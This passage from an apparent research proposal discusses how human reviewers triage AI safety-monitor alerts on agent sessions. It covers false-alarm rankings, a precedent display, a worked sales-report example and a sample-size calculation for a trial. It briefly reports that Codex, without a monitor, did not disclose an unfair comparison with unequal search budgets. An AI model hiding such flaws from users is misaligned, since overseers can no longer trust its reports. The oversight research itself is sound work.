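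The table shows how many false alarms a person would find by reading from the top of each list. The figures for random order are calculated from the 239 false alarms among the 510 alerts. The other figures are averages over repeated runs where the runs gave different results.

| Order of the alerts | False alarms in the first 27 | In the first 52 | In the first 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.7 | 24.4 | 48.7 |
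| Monitor's own score | 12.0 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| A language model's second opinion | 18.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' ranking | 22.7 | 37.0 | 65.0 |

The monitors' own scores were no better than random order at separating false alarms from real violations. The new ranking, which is meant to put false alarms first, did much better, but about 4 of its first 27 alerts were still real violations. A reviewer who knew how the software had sorted the list might dismiss those too quickly. This order also leaves real violations for last, which doesn't suit a team that has 30 minutes to respond.

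Yan and colleagues scored the rankings against the benchmarks' labels, without human reviewers, so their experiments measured which alerts a person would see but not what the person would decide.

The paper also warns that sessions a monitor correctly cleared are poor examples of its false alarms, because something about the false alarms made the monitor flag them. A reviewer checking whether an alert is false will probably learn more from a precedent that was itself a false alarm than from a session that never looked suspicious.

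### Finding the evidence in a long session

A reviewer also has to find the few steps in a log that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tested how well language models do this on 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The models saw each session only up to the objection. They had to name the decision the user should check and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it.

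With the original log, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. The paper's own method raised this to between 37% and 61%. It uses ordinary software to divide the log into numbered pieces, then groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it. Each piece keeps a record of its location in the log, so a reader can open the original.

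Long sessions were harder. With the original log, three of the models gave a correct citation in an average of 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third. The new method raised the average for the longest third to 53%.

People checked the benchmark's answers and reached final agreement on 93 of the 100 sessions. The experiments scored the models' output, not people's decisions. The paper also describes five demonstrations with Codex. In one, an agent's new method scored higher than the old one, but the monitor found that the two had unequal search budgets and told the user that the comparison was unfair. Without the monitor, Codex hadn't disclosed these problems. The demonstrations give examples of useful warnings but don't measure how often people would act on them correctly.

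### A proposed precedent display

The display proposed here would show three past sessions beside an alert. The first is the most similar alert that careful review upheld, and the second is the most similar alert that it dismissed, so one of the two is always a contrast example. The third is the most similar session that the monitor cleared and an auditor confirmed as harmless. This third session may help the reviewer work out what triggered the alert, because the monitor did not flag it despite the similarity.

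Before opening the precedents, the reviewer would write one sentence about what the agent did, so that the precedents don't influence that description. People sometimes decide before seeing a verdict for the same reason. The precedents would not be binding.

| Shown with each precedent | Reason |
|---|---|
| Adjudicated outcome and the reviewers' reason | The monitor's verdict or one hurried decision may be wrong |
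| Monitor's verdict at the time, and its version | The reviewer can see past mistakes and whether an update may have fixed them |
| Date and version of the rule | An outcome may no longer hold under the current rule |
| Number of near-duplicates it stands for | Many copies of one event are not independent evidence |
| Short summary, with links to the relevant steps | Few reviewers have time to read three more logs |

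Software would remove near-duplicates before searching the archive. Sessions from the same automated job or template would count as one case unless reviewers had investigated them separately. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one outside partner built all four evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet. If the archive listed these as four separate cases, one partner's setup would look like a broad pattern.

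Cases decided under an old rule would stay in the archive, but reviewers would see them only if someone had reassessed them under the new rule. The archive would also label red-team tests, since a staged violation may be more obvious than a real one.

OpenAI argues that its monitor limits how much of employees' work other people read, because reviewers see only suspicious sessions. This design would reduce that privacy, since auditing cleared sessions and then displaying them would expose more ordinary work. The summaries should therefore leave out names and anything else the reviewer doesn't need.

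### One alert worked through

In this invented example, an analyst asks an agent on 2 December to speed up a weekly sales report. The agent copies a table to a shared folder, runs the report from the copy and deletes the copy 20 minutes later. The table has columns for names and email addresses. The monitor flags the session as "customer data outside approved storage", with moderate severity. The current rule, version 3, allows agents to copy customer data only to folders on an approved list, and the shared folder isn't on it.

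The reviewer writes, "The agent copied a table with name and email columns to an unapproved folder." The tool then searches the archive. The closest match is a session from July, in which an agent did almost exactly the same thing and reviewers dismissed the alert. The tool leaves this session out because version 2 of the rule, which was in force in July, allowed temporary copies in any internal folder.

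The next nine matches all come from one nightly job in October. Reviewers investigated the first and applied the same outcome to the other eight. A tool that simply showed the five closest current cases would have filled the screen with upheld alerts, and the reviewer might have seen five confirmations where there was only one decision. The proposed tool shows the first session and notes that it stands for nine. The display then contains these three cases, all decided under version 3:

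| Past session | What the agent did | Monitor's verdict | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October (stands for nine) | Copied a table with name and email columns to the shared folder | Flagged, moderate | Violation: the table held real customers' details |
| 6 November | Copied a table with the same columns to the shared folder | Flagged, moderate | Harmless: another program had already replaced the details with random text |
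| 20 November | Copied a table of sales totals to the shared folder | Cleared | Harmless: the table had no customer details |

The monitor cleared the session without name and email columns and flagged the two that had them, so it may have reacted to the column names. But the outcomes of the two flagged sessions depended on whether the table held real people's details. The reviewer therefore checks this for the new table. The company's data catalogue lists it as a set of made-up customers for testing, so the reviewer dismisses the alert. If the catalogue had listed the customers as real, the reviewer would have had good reason to uphold the alert.

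As with the database alert, highlights or a written rationale based only on the log would have left out the document that settled the question. A reviewer who knows the company's data well might have checked the catalogue without help.

Before a reviewer's decision enters the archive as a precedent, a second person should judge the session without seeing the first reviewer's answer, and a third should settle any disagreement. A company with about 200 alerts a month, as OpenAI had in March, could do this for every alert, but one with Anthropic's 100,000 flagged transcripts a week would have to choose a sample.

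### Sessions that share a topic but not the conduct

The search in that example worked because the reviewer's sentence described the conduct. A search that compared whole logs could fail. Suppose a session has 400 steps, of which 397 are ordinary work on a sales report and 3 copy customer data. If the software scored similarity by the share of matching steps, a harmless session with the same 397 steps would score 99%. A payroll session with the same 3 copying steps would be the better precedent, but it would score less than 1%.

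Real search software compares meaning in subtler ways, but a few important steps can still have little effect on the results when there are hundreds of routine ones. Searching only on the suspicious steps, the steps just before them and the user's request would address this. But someone has to identify the suspicious steps first, and the results for long coding sessions suggest that a monitor often picks the wrong ones. The search would then return precedents for conduct that wasn't in question.

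Searching on the reviewer's own sentence avoids this dependence on the monitor, but it adds some work and fails if the reviewer has also overlooked the important step. A tool could run both searches and show the reviewer when the results differ, since this may mean that the monitor flagged something different from what the reviewer noticed.

### New behaviour without a precedent

A search for the nearest case always returns something, even when nothing in the archive is close. Agents get new tools and models, and each change can produce behavior that nobody has reviewed. A reviewer who sees three loosely related sessions may assume the new alert is a familiar kind of false alarm.

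The display therefore needs a minimum similarity score, below which it shows that no close precedent was found. A company could set this cut-off by asking people to judge whether a few hundred past matches were relevant, then choosing the score below which most were not. Alerts without a close precedent could go to a senior reviewer or straight to a panel, and the decision would be added to the archive as a new precedent.

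The most serious alerts are the most likely to lack a precedent. No real session had reached OpenAI's highest severity level by March, so the first that does would have no real equivalent in that archive. OpenAI tests its newer system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and a tool could show reviewers simulated cases if it labelled them clearly. The lack of a precedent should never be a reason to dismiss an alert.

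### Copied mistakes

Even careful review leaves some wrong labels. Suppose a display shows five precedents, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one wrong label is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Showing fewer cases reduces this risk to 27% with three precedents and 19% with two. But an error in a small display can do more damage. If the only dismissed alert on the screen should have been upheld, the reviewer sees no other dismissed alert that might make them doubt it. Improving the labels helps more than showing fewer cases. If careful review cut the error rate to 2%, the chance of at least one wrong label among five precedents would fall to about 10%.

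Copied labels make this figure misleading. If four later reviewers followed one decision that had a 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong label is only 10%, but if one label is wrong, all five are. If the five labels were independent, each with a 10% chance of error, the chance that three or more are wrong would be under 1%.

Repeated errors are a particular danger with agents because one automated job can produce hundreds of nearly identical sessions. If the first reviewer misunderstands the job, every later session will seem to have a perfect precedent. A fresh reviewer could regularly judge the most frequently shown precedents without seeing their recorded outcomes, which would catch some of these mistakes.

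### A trial with four formats

Whether this display helps people catch a monitor's mistakes is a question for an experiment. Every participant would see the user's request, the full log, the company's rules and the monitor's verdict. They could open related documents, such as tickets and data catalogues. Random assignment would put each participant in one of four groups:

- Verdict only.
- Highlights on the steps that most affected the verdict.
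- A written rationale from the monitor.
- The precedent display.

Software could produce the highlights by deleting one step at a time, running the monitor again and recording how much its suspicion score changed. The rationale should come from a strong current model, because a weak one would make precedents look better by comparison. All four formats should have the same time limit, so that precedents don't benefit merely from making people spend longer.

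The trial needs items with known answers. Planted violations are one source, because the organisers know exactly what they changed. For another part of its benchmark, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* changed how working programs behaved and wrote a test for each change. Each test passed on the original program and failed on the changed one, so the right answer did not depend on anyone's opinion. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, so the trial should also include real sessions that a panel has judged without seeing the monitor's verdict.

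Each participant could judge 40 sessions, ten of each kind:

| | Monitor flagged it | Monitor cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 10 true alerts | 10 missed cases |
| No violation | 10 false alarms | 10 correctly cleared sessions |

The monitor is wrong on 20 of these 40 sessions, far more often than in an audit of cleared sessions. Participants who notice this might become unusually suspicious. The organisers should therefore report results for the four kinds of session separately, so that a company can weight them to match its own mix. The bird and loan trials relied on a handful of AI errors. This trial should draw on a pool of perhaps 200 errors and give each participant a random 20.

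As with planted test items, the organisers would have to hide every trial session and its near-duplicates from the search. They should also fix the search settings before the trial and report afterwards how often copying the closest precedent's outcome would have been right.

The main result would be the share of the monitor's errors that participants caught. The study would also report d', which measures how well participants distinguish wrong verdicts from correct ones, to show whether only their criterion for rejecting a verdict had moved. For example, if participants caught 60% of errors instead of 50% but accepted 72% of correct verdicts instead of 80%, d' would stay at 0.84.

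### How many judgments the trial needs

Suppose the organisers want to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in errors caught. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists (80% power), and they accept a 5% chance of a false positive. A standard formula for comparing two proportions is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.55. The result is about 388 judgments of monitor errors in each group. Judgments of correct verdicts don't count towards this number.

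The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but 20 judgments by one person are not. A careful reviewer will catch more errors than average throughout, and a hurried one fewer. The within-reviewer correlation measures this similarity. If it is 0.05, the number of judgments has to grow by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

So each group needs about 757 judgments of errors, which requires 38 people, or 152 in the whole trial. If each person judges 40 sessions at ten minutes per session, the trial would take about 1,000 hours of reviewing.

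Several assumptions could raise this number:

| Change to the plan | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Three comparisons between groups, with a stricter threshold for each | 51 |
| Within-reviewer correlation of 0.15 instead of 0.05 | 75 |
| Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% instead of 60% | 153 |

A small pilot could estimate the correlation before the organisers commit to a size. Even if each person judged 100 errors instead of 20, each group would still need 24 people. The calculation also treats the errors as interchangeable. If precedents helped a great deal with some errors and not at all with others, the trial would also need a larger pool of errors.

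A company that gets seven alerts a day is unlikely to employ 152 reviewers, so the organisers could recruit software engineers and security analysts, teach them the rules and give them practice with the display. A smaller study could then check the result with a company's own reviewers. Each reviewer would see precedents on a random half of the sessions and only the verdict on the rest, so that differences between reviewers largely cancelled out. This would take roughly 776 judgments of errors, or about 65 from each of 12 reviewers. But reviewers would remember what the precedents had taught them and apply it to sessions without any, which would make the display look less useful than it was.
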